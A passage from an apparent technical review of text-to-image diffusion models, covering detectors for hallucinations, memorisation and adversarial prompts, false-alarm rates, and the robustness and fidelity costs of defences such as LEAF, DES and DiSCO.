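At every denoising step, the network's noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture. In an ordinary run the estimate settles down as the noise disappears. Aithal and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, found that it keeps changing in some runs that end in something unlike the training data, such as a hand with six fingers. They measure this as

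V = 1/|T₂ − T₁| · Σₜ ( x̂₀(t) − x̄₀ )²

where x̂₀(t) is the estimate at step t and x̄₀ is its average between steps T₁ and T₂.

Their explanation is that a neural network learns a smooth transition between clusters of training examples, whereas a perfect denoiser would switch abruptly from one to the next. A run can then get stuck between clusters, where small changes in the noisy picture change the estimate a lot. When they replaced the network's prediction with the mathematically exact one in a toy problem, no samples landed between the clusters.

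The measure did very well on toy data. With points drawn from three bell curves, it removed 95 per cent of the impossible samples and kept 98 per cent of the possible ones. With pictures of simple shapes, both figures were 95 per cent. The measure worked best over the last 15 steps for the bell curves, but over steps 850 to 700 (counting down from 1,000) for the shapes. Anyone applying it to a new model would have to choose the window of steps again.

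Malformed hands were harder to detect. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs and labelled about 130 of the images it generated, 40 with malformed hands and 88 with normal ones. The measure removed 80 per cent of the malformed hands and kept 81 per cent of the normal ones, so it flagged 32 malformed hands correctly and about 17 normal hands by mistake. The model took no text prompts, so this doesn't show whether the measure can recognise an adversarial prompt.

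The question remains open in newer work. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the variance as only a partial measure of structural errors and compares it with a measure of local instability, again on images of hands. *RODS* (2025) points out that the field has no common definition of a hallucination and no standard benchmark, so a success rate on fingers is hard to compare with one on missing cats.

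Some evidence comes from text-to-image models. *Taming the Tri-Space Tension* (2025) described the normal path for each prompt by the mean and covariance of the noisy grids at every step, then reconstructed the paths of failed images. These paths departed from normal early, whether the failure concerned meaning, structure or facts. The failures also formed clusters, which three annotators labelled by type after reviewing 50 examples from each. This is the closest thing to a signature shared by prompts with different wording, and the early departure fits the evidence that layout forms in the first steps. But the researchers already knew which images had failed. They also reconstructed the paths by working backwards from the finished images, so these paths may differ from the ones that produced the images.

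For image structure, it would make sense to run an object detector on the successive estimates instead of measuring changes in every pixel. This would make it easy to see a rider drift across the frame while the grass stays the same. But early estimates are blurred, so the detector would miss some objects at the steps that matter most for layout.

### Signals from finished images

The simplest signal in the output is how much the images vary between seeds. A memorised prompt should give nearly identical images, and Wen and colleagues used this as a baseline for their own method. When they compared four finished images per prompt using a network trained to detect copies, the AUC was 0.878. A threshold that flagged 1 per cent of the controls caught 52.5 per cent of the memorised prompts. With 32 images, the AUC rose to 0.940, but the share caught rose only to 53.0 per cent. Comparing pixels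 directly gave an AUC below 0.7.

High diversity is harder to interpret. Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested the assumption that a generator produces less similar pictures when it is uncertain. They generated two images per prompt with four models and compared ordinary prompts with descriptions of microscope images, which they expected to be unfamiliar to the models. The AUC with LPIPS was only 0.24. Because this is well below 0.5, the microscope pictures were usually more alike than the ordinary ones, contrary to the assumption. On 1,000 adversarial prompts, the AUC was 0.48 with LPIPS and 0.55 with pixel differences, so diversity was almost useless for detecting them.

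*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains why spread alone is misleading. For one denoising step, with θ standing for the network's parameters, the total variance divides into two parts:

Cov(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = E_θ[ Cov(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, θ) ] + Cov_θ( E[ xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, θ ] )

Variation in generated images has two sources. One is the randomness of sampling from a fixed model. The other is disagreement between the different models that the training data could plausibly have produced, which would indicate whether the model has learned too little about a subject. Changing the seed in a single model reveals only the first. A prompt for "a landscape" can give very different pictures even if the model has learned landscapes well.

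An operator can also use structural descriptors to measure how far an image lies from a reference set of benign images. Images far from a set drawn from all ordinary prompts are unusual overall, while those far from a set generated from paraphrases of the same request are unusual for their prompt. Generating paraphrase images for every request takes much more compute, and it isn't possible for a nonsense word, which can't be paraphrased.

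Franchi and colleagues' own method, PUNC, compares texts. A vision-language model captions the generated image, and the method then measures how well the caption and the prompt agree. If each text contains a set of concepts, then

recall = shared concepts / concepts in the prompt

precision = shared concepts / concepts in the caption

Suppose the prompt contains "astronaut", "horse" and "riding", and the caption contains these as well as "desert" and "sunset". Recall is 3/3 and precision is 3/5. Low recall suggests that the generator can't depict something in the prompt, while low precision suggests that the prompt left much of the image unspecified. In practice, the method counts matching words or compares word embeddings, because nobody can list concepts exactly.

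The table gives averages over Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, SDXS and PixArt-Σ, always against detailed descriptions of everyday objects.

| Prompts | Measure | AUC, matching words | AUC, comparing embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | Recall | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Satellite and aerial images | Recall | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Textures | Recall | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Short and vague | Precision | 1.00 | 0.59 |
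| Adversarial | Precision | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Misspelled | Precision | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The perfect score for vague prompts is mostly an effect of length. "An image of a tench" has only five words, so a detailed caption will contain many others, whatever the generator did. The ordinary prompts in the test were long descriptions written by GPT-4, but the same measure would flag a short everyday prompt such as "an astronaut riding a horse". The results for misspelled prompts are another reason for caution, because matching words ranked most of them as less uncertain than the originals, while comparing embeddings gave the opposite result.

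For adversarial prompts, an AUC of 0.67 is better than any of the image comparisons achieved, but far too low to rely on. Like CLIPScore, PUNC reveals little about layout, because Franchi and colleagues designed it to ignore differences in object position that don't change the picture's meaning.

### What outsiders can measure

The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, a person can inspect the model's parameters and internal activity. With grey-box access, they can see the intermediate output at each step. With black-box access, they can see only the finished images.

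Reading attention maps normally requires white-box access. Measuring the variance of the estimates requires only intermediate outputs, and so does measuring the gap if the service exposes both noise predictions. The company that runs a closed generator can measure all three, but its users generally can't. The variance also requires several denoising steps, so it has no direct equivalent in a one-step model like SDXS.

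Outsiders can still measure diversity, distance from a reference set and agreement with a caption. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) likewise treats text-to-video generators as unknown random functions from a prompt to a video. It lists vague prompts, randomness in the physical world and limited training data as separate sources of uncertainty. A user who sees only the output has trouble telling them apart. A prompt rewriter adds another source. If it turns "a horse" into a description of a horse on a beach at dawn, the caption will include the beach, and PUNC will measure a mismatch that the generator didn't cause.

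### Three honest prompts

A detector has to cope with honest prompts that happen to be unusual as well as adversarial ones, so a test needs both. Suppose one user types an invented word, another asks for a microscope image of a rare alga, and a third asks for a white canvas with one small black dot near the bottom. Suppose also that the generator draws the alga and the dot correctly. The table shows whether each signal would probably raise an alarm. Most entries are inferences from how the signals work.

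| Signal | Invented word | Rare alga | Nearly empty canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap between predictions | Rarely | Only if memorised | Unknown |
| Similar attention maps | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly |
| Changing estimates | Unknown | Possibly | Probably not |
| Low diversity over seeds | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| Distance from ordinary images | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreement with a caption | Probably | Probably | Possibly |

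We have indirect measurements of the gap for invented words. Wen and colleagues' 2,000 controls included 500 random strings. At the threshold that flagged 1 per cent of the controls, there were 20 false alarms. Even if all 20 were random strings, the detector did not flag at least 96 per cent of the random strings. A detector for memorised images is therefore likely to miss nonsense. A detector for unusually small gaps might find it, unless the word has an accidental meaning, like "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and the gap therefore looks ordinary. The caption is a more obvious test, since no caption is likely to contain "Greagoft".

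An alarm for the invented word may be correct, since the generator may have failed to interpret the prompt, but it would be a mistake to treat the user as an attacker.

The alga is a harder problem, because the caption method has an AUC of about 0.9 for microscope prompts. That makes it good at finding subjects a model knows poorly, but as a way to find attacks, it ranks biologists' honest prompts as more suspicious than ordinary ones, and does so more reliably than it detects adversarial prompts. Requests for famous pictures cause a similar problem for the gap. Wen and colleagues list a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave* as an example of memorisation, but a person who asks for that painting by name presumably wants a close copy.

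The image comparisons would flag the nearly empty canvas even though it is exactly what the user asked for. Correct images of one dot in one place look alike under every seed and differ from nearly everything else the generator produces. The attention maps might also resemble each other, since most of the picture contains nothing for a word to match. Comparing the image with the request would show that it is correct, but only if the checker treats "nearly empty" as a description of the canvas and not of a missing object.

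### Why most alarms would be false

Adversarial prompts are presumably rare among the prompts a service receives, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 prompts, it would catch 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be correct.

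The detectors described above would do worse at the same frequency. If 1 prompt in 1,000 led to a memorised image, about 5 per cent of the alarms from the first-step gap would be correct, based on Joo and colleagues' figures. If 1 prompt in 1,000 contained a Villan Diffusion trigger and F flagged half of all benign prompts, about 1 alarm in 500 would be correct.

A detector that catches 95 per cent of its targets would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 benign prompts for half of its alarms to be correct. Demonstrating such a low rate requires many control prompts. At the strictest threshold that Joo and colleagues report, the gap flagged 32.2 per cent of the memorised prompts and none of the 500 ordinary ones. But even if its underlying false-alarm rate were 0.6 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 500, and only about 5 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

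Checking at every denoising step adds false alarms, just as testing many descriptors does. With 18 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, 60 per cent of ordinary runs would trigger at least one. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compare two ways to prevent this. The standard correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. Their alternative records the highest score each control run reaches at any step and sets one threshold on those maxima.

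They tested both methods on a small model that generates tiny pictures without prompts, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Dividing the rate was too cautious and gave about 2 per cent, because scores at neighbouring steps rise and fall together. Using the maxima gave 4.4 to 5.0 per cent and, with one of the two signals, raised the alarm considerably earlier. Both methods caught more than 99 per cent of the memorised images, but the test left out borderline cases, so real performance would be lower.

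The alternative also needs fewer control runs, at least 1/α − 1 for a permitted false-alarm rate α, compared with 18/α − 1 for the standard correction over 18 steps. At a rate low enough for half of the alarms in the example above to be correct, that is a little over 1,000 runs compared with nearly 19,000. The guarantee only holds if new benign prompts resemble the controls. If a service calibrates its detector on holiday photographs and then receives thousands of requests for nearly empty minimalist posters, its false-alarm rate will rise even though the detector hasn't changed.

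A second test on the flagged prompts helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also catches 95 per cent of adversarial prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If its errors are independent of the first test's, about 90 adversarial prompts and 10 others remain flagged, so 90 per cent of the remaining alarms are right. But tests for low diversity and for distance from ordinary images would both flag the nearly empty canvas. If the second test repeated 30 per cent of the first one's false alarms, only 23 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. The halving test is a better second stage because it checks for a cause. It is too slow to run on all 100,000 prompts, but it can be run on the 1,094 flagged by the first test.

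## What makes generators more robust, and at what cost

If most of a detector's alarms are false, it may be better to build a generator whose images strange prompts can't change very much. Developers can retrain the text encoder, correct the prompt before it reaches the encoder, or add words that counteract its effect. Any of these can also make the generator respond less to what people ask for, and the usual scores may not show the loss.

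### Average, worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Robustness is a bound on how far a generator's output moves under a stated set of changes to the prompt. The set matters because some change of wording will always move the picture. Let D(p, p′) be the structural displacement between a prompt p and a changed version p′. Over the permitted changes, the three common versions of robustness are

worst case = max D(p, p′)

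average = E[ D(p, p′) ]

probabilistic = Pr[ D(p, p′) ≤ t ]

The average and the probability need a rule for drawing changes at random, and the probability also needs a tolerance t.

The same generator can look very different depending on whether it is judged by its average displacement, its chance of staying within a tolerance, or its worst case. The astronaut prompt has 1,118 possible single-character replacements. Suppose 1,100 of them move the rider by 1 per cent of the frame's width and the other 18 move him by 30 per cent. The average displacement is then about 1.5 per cent, and the chance of staying within a tolerance of 5 per cent is 98.4 per cent, but the worst case is 30 per cent. Few careless typists would notice a problem, but someone trying replacements at random would find one of the 18 after about 60 attempts.

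The worst case is also the hardest to establish. Testing all 1,118 single-character replacements is feasible, but there are about 610,000 ways to replace two characters. A partial search shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst string it finds, but not how much worse it could be.

A generator that ignored its prompt would score perfectly on all three measures. If it drew the same range of beach scenes for every prompt, no edit to the prompt would change that range, so every displacement would be zero. A robustness score should therefore be reported alongside a measure of how far the output moves when it should. In the earlier invented example, an adversarial string moved the rider by 0.12 of the frame's width and a plain instruction moved him by 0.20. Suppose a defence reduces these to 0.06 and 0.05. It halves the string's effect, but the string now moves the rider further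 than the instruction does.

### Testing with random typos

The probabilistic version for image generators comes from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*. They define the robustness of a prompt as

R(p) = Σ Pr(p′) · 1[ q(· | p′) = q(· | p) ]

where the last factor is 1 if the two prompts give the same distribution of images and 0 otherwise. The sum covers random typos whose CLIP text embedding stays sufficiently similar to the original's. The typos insert, delete, replace or swap letters, or hit a neighbouring key, in a set share of the words.

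ProTIP uses CLIPScore to compare both sets of images with the original prompt, and counts a typo as harmful if its images score significantly lower. This test is looser than checking that the two distributions are identical, which no finite number of images can show. A typo that pushed the rider into a corner could pass, because CLIPScore measures content. A typo could also pass if the test used too few images. The embedding filter may also make the generator look more robust, because it removes the typos that move CLIP's embedding furthest, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode prompts.

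To save computation, ProTIP checks the results at up to five stages and stops once the outcome is clear. For one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with typos in 10 per cent of the words, 347 of 400 typos (about 87 per cent) passed. The average over 36 prompts seems to be lower. Before the last stage, the test had already classed an average of 103 typos per prompt as harmful, about a quarter if each prompt had 400 typos.

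ProTIP can also certify that robustness exceeds a target, such as 80 per cent. It subtracts a margin of error from the observed pass rate and stops when the result reaches the target. The margin after n typos, with a permitted error probability σ, is

ε = √( [ 0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ)/1.8 ] / n )

Zhang and colleagues report reaching the 80 per cent target for one prompt after 70 to 100 typos, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. With natural logarithms and σ = 0.05, the margin after 100 typos is 0.24, so even a perfect record would certify only 76 per cent. The experiments may have used a different formula from the printed one.

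The same study ran prompts through three spelling and grammar correctors before they reached the generator. All three could improve robustness, and a simple tool, Autocorrect, did best over 36 prompts. Such tools suit random typos but are a weak defence against an attack that searches for edits the corrector gets wrong. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites earlier work on language models in which attacks easily broke typo correctors. A corrector could also damage an ordinary prompt by changing an invented name such as "snorvel" into the nearest dictionary word.

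### Training the text encoder against edits

The character search described earlier served to test a defence called LEAF. The idea behind LEAF is to retrain CLIP's text encoder so that a slightly altered caption gets nearly the same embedding as the original caption. The training solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over S′ ‖ f₀(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′) ‖²

Here f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the new one, Sᵢ is a caption, and S′ is any permitted edit of it. The target is always the original encoder's embedding of the clean caption, so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the rest of the generator.

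Finding the worst edit for every caption would take too long, so LEAF approximates it. For each caption, the training program tries a space in 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding most. The main encoders trained this way for 30 passes over 80,000 captions, with one edit per caption.

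The test uses a stronger attack, Charmer, which checks every position in the text before trying characters in the 20 most promising ones. On a small encoder, Charmer took 118 seconds to attack 128 sentences, while LEAF's attack took 3 seconds. Training with either attack gave almost the same protection. In the image tests, Charmer searched for new edits against each encoder, which is fairer than reusing strings that worked on the old one.

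Both the training and the image tests excluded edits that create a new English word. When the researchers lifted this rule, Charmer turned "bear" into "beer" and a "stop" sign into a "shop" sign, and the generator drew what the altered text described. Counting that as a failure would penalise the generator for following its prompt. The rule relies on a dictionary, so it missed a few words, such as "smurf".

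The table shows how well the images fit the original COCO captions. The scores are 100 times the cosine similarity, without CLIPScore's usual factor of 2.5.

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
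| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

LEAF helps but doesn't stop the decline. With three characters changed, the retrained encoders do about as well as the original ones with two, so an attacker has to change roughly one more character to have the same effect. The benefit for a single edit is small in Stable Diffusion 1.5. On captions from another collection, Flickr30k, the LEAF version scored slightly lower than the original after one edit (30.37 against 30.72) and scored higher only after two.

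The improvement looks much larger in the embeddings than in the images. After one edit, the similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered captions averaged 0.56 with Stable Diffusion 1.5's own encoder and 0.87 with LEAF's. The fit of the images rose by only 0.43 points. The effect of a search or defence on embeddings may therefore be a poor estimate of its effect on images.

An encoder can also raise this similarity by moving all texts closer together, which makes it more like the generator that ignores its prompt. Something like this happened when the researchers trained without the rule against new words. The embeddings of different object names moved closer together, and the encoder's accuracy at matching photographs with those names fell from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent, or to 53.3 per cent with two edits per caption. With the rule, accuracy was 72.6 per cent, or 70.5 per cent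 with two edits. The training objective explains much of this, because without the rule it rewards the encoder for giving "beer" the same embedding as "bear".

### Losses that FID and CLIPScore miss

Retraining a text encoder for safety can cause a similar contraction. To stop a generator from producing prohibited content, the training moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards those of safe ones. Developers usually check the effect on ordinary prompts with FID and CLIPScore. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also uses TIFA, which checks whether the objects, attributes, counts and relations in the prompt appear in the picture.

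| Measure on ordinary prompts | Original generator | After DES, a recent safety method |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 17.23 | 16.23 |
| CLIPScore | 26.5 | 25.5 |
| TIFA | 76.3 | 71.6 |

Under DES, FID improved, but TIFA fell by 6.2 per cent of its original value, and by 13.0 per cent on prompts about food. Another method, Adv-Unlearn, brought TIFA down to 63.1. CLIPScore partly reflected the loss under DES, falling by one point. That drop may not be negligible, because a single adversarially chosen character lowers Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by only about four points in the LEAF test, although the two tests aren't strictly comparable. People seem to overlook the loss partly because they treat small changes in CLIPScore as harmless. LEAF's half-point loss on clean captions could also hide errors in counts or attributes.

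Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to changes in the text encoder. They measure the spread of the embeddings of B ordinary prompts as

S = (1/B) · Σᵢ ‖ zᵢ − z̄ ‖²

where zᵢ is the embedding of prompt i, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the mean. If every prompt had the same embedding, S would be 0 and the generator would have nothing to tell one request from another. DES reduced the spread to 80 per cent of its original value and Adv-Unlearn to 72 per cent.

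They also measured the overlap between each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after the training, dividing the number of prompts in both lists by the number in either. If four of the five remain, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Under DES, TIFA scores fell more for prompt categories with less overlap (r = −0.90) and for those with less remaining spread (r = −0.86). These are correlations across the categories of one benchmark, so they don't show that the contraction caused the errors.

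Yousaf and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the training. They added two penalties to DES, one for reducing the spread and one for disturbing the similarities between neighbouring prompts. TIFA recovered to 75.4 and CLIPScore to 26.4, while the average success rate of attacks was 1.2 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the original generator. The penalties also keep the new encoder closer to the old one in general, which might explain some of the recovery. Still, most of the loss of fidelity was evidently unnecessary for safety.

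DES lowered scores very little on prompts about spatial relations, so the damage to requested layouts may be smaller than the overall score suggests. TIFA doesn't measure changes in layouts that the prompt leaves open. A generator with a safer encoder could put every rider in the same spot and still score well on the questions about the horse.

### Changing the prompt instead

An operator who can't retrain the encoder can still change the text that reaches it. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a suffix to prompts that have produced unsafe images. Its main tests concern nudity, so they don't measure image structure, but they show how this kind of intervention can affect a request.

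DiSCO first generates an image from the user's prompt and leaves the prompt alone if the image passes a nudity detector. Otherwise a language model, Llama 3 8B, proposes continuations of the prompt, one token at a time. DiSCO makes a rough image from each candidate in four denoising steps and computes

J = 0.5 · (mean similarity to safe images) − 0.5 · (mean similarity to unsafe images)

DiSCO computes the similarities with CLIP. It samples the reference images from 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures, which were made by the same generator and labelled by people. After each token, DiSCO keeps the four best candidates, and after 12 tokens the best one becomes the new prompt.

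The table averages the results over four sets of adversarial prompts. The CLIPScores come from 100 ordinary captions, each with a suffix added.

| Generator | Unsafe images | Unsafe images with DiSCO | CLIPScore | CLIPScore with DiSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1% | 46.2% | 26.5 | 25.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7% | 28.1% | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9% | 9.8% | 26.4 | 25.4 |
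| Flux | 40.7% | 22.1% | 26.4 | 24.9 |

The counting method somewhat favours DiSCO. A prompt whose first image passed counts as safe both before and after DiSCO is applied, so the share of unsafe prompts cannot rise. Some prompts whose first image failed would also pass if retried with a new seed and no suffix.

Most of DiSCO's effect required no search. Among 340 prompts whose first image was unsafe, adding a suffix without any search gave a safe image in 26.8 per cent of cases, nearly three-quarters of the 36.9 per cent that DiSCO achieved.

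In normal use, ordinary prompts pass through unchanged unless the detector raises a false alarm. When DiSCO intervenes, the suffix can change more than the unsafe content. Zhang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.84 to 0.92 between the CLIP text embeddings of the original and extended prompts, which they take as a sign that the meaning survives. But the suffix occasionally added a subject that is very common in training data, such as the Minions from the animated films, which then dominated the picture. One published suffix includes the words "no people, copy space". Copy space is the empty area that stock photographers leave for text, so these words amount to an instruction to remove the people and leave part of the frame empty.

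The search is also slow. It makes 180 rough images for each flagged prompt and took 72 to 140 seconds, depending on the generator and hardware. For Flux, which needs only four steps to finish a picture, the search takes about 190 times as much computation as making a single image.

DiSCO keeps the user's words, but the rewriters in many current products replace them, so we can't infer from DiSCO's results how well a general rewriter handles typos or nonsense. A rewriter may correct a typo or misinterpret it. Even when the prompt is correct, the rewriter may specify positions for objects that the user left unplaced.

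A test of prompt rewriting should include two comparisons. Comparing images from rewritten prompts with typos to images from rewritten originals shows how much of the typos' effect remains. Comparing images from rewritten originals to images from originals sent straight to the generator shows how much drift the rewriter adds. Both comparisons need several rewrites of each prompt, because a rewriter may give a different description each time.

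That randomness can make a system look more robust than it is. In the invented generator, the rider's position has a standard deviation of 0.08 over seeds, so an adversarial shift of 0.12 equals 1.5 standard deviations. If a rewriter adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.10, the total becomes √(0.08² + 0.10²), or about 0.13. The same shift then equals only 0.9 standard deviations, even though the string moves the rider just as far. Studies of rewriters should therefore report the shift both as a distance and in standard deviations.

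### Are newer models more robust?

The available comparisons don't show generators becoming steadily more robust, and most of the models compared are old. In ProTIP's test with random typos, the average number of harmful typos per prompt before the last stage was 108 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 103 for version 1.5, and 112 for SDXL-Turbo, the newest of the three. The counts vary so much between prompts that these small differences mean little.

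SDXL did somewhat better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 under the character search. With the original encoders, its CLIPScore losses were 9 to 15 per cent smaller, depending on the number of edits. This could be because SDXL uses two text encoders, and an edit that disturbs one may disturb the other less.

The attacks in the DiSCO study succeeded much less often on Stable Diffusion 3 than on versions 1.4 and 2.0, but Flux was barely more resistant than version 2.0. On one set of prompts, Ring-A-Bell, 93.7 per cent of Flux's images were unsafe, the highest rate of the four generators. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a generator is robust. The study reused published attack prompts, some of which had been optimised using a particular model's internals, so they may transfer badly to a newer architecture. A generator trained on few nude images would also have a low rate, even if prompts could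 easily change its output in other ways.

The word-order test is the closest thing to a comparison of layout across model generations. Swapping two nouns had a much larger effect on newer models such as Qwen-Image than on SDXL.

Greater sensitivity to word order could be a side effect of giving the text more control over the layout. If the layout depends mainly on the seed, accidental features of the wording will have little effect on it, but so will plain instructions. Qwen-Image fits this explanation fairly well, since it also placed simple shapes more accurately than most open models in the Violin benchmark. FLUX doesn't fit, because it responds to word order almost as strongly but placed the shapes much less accurately.
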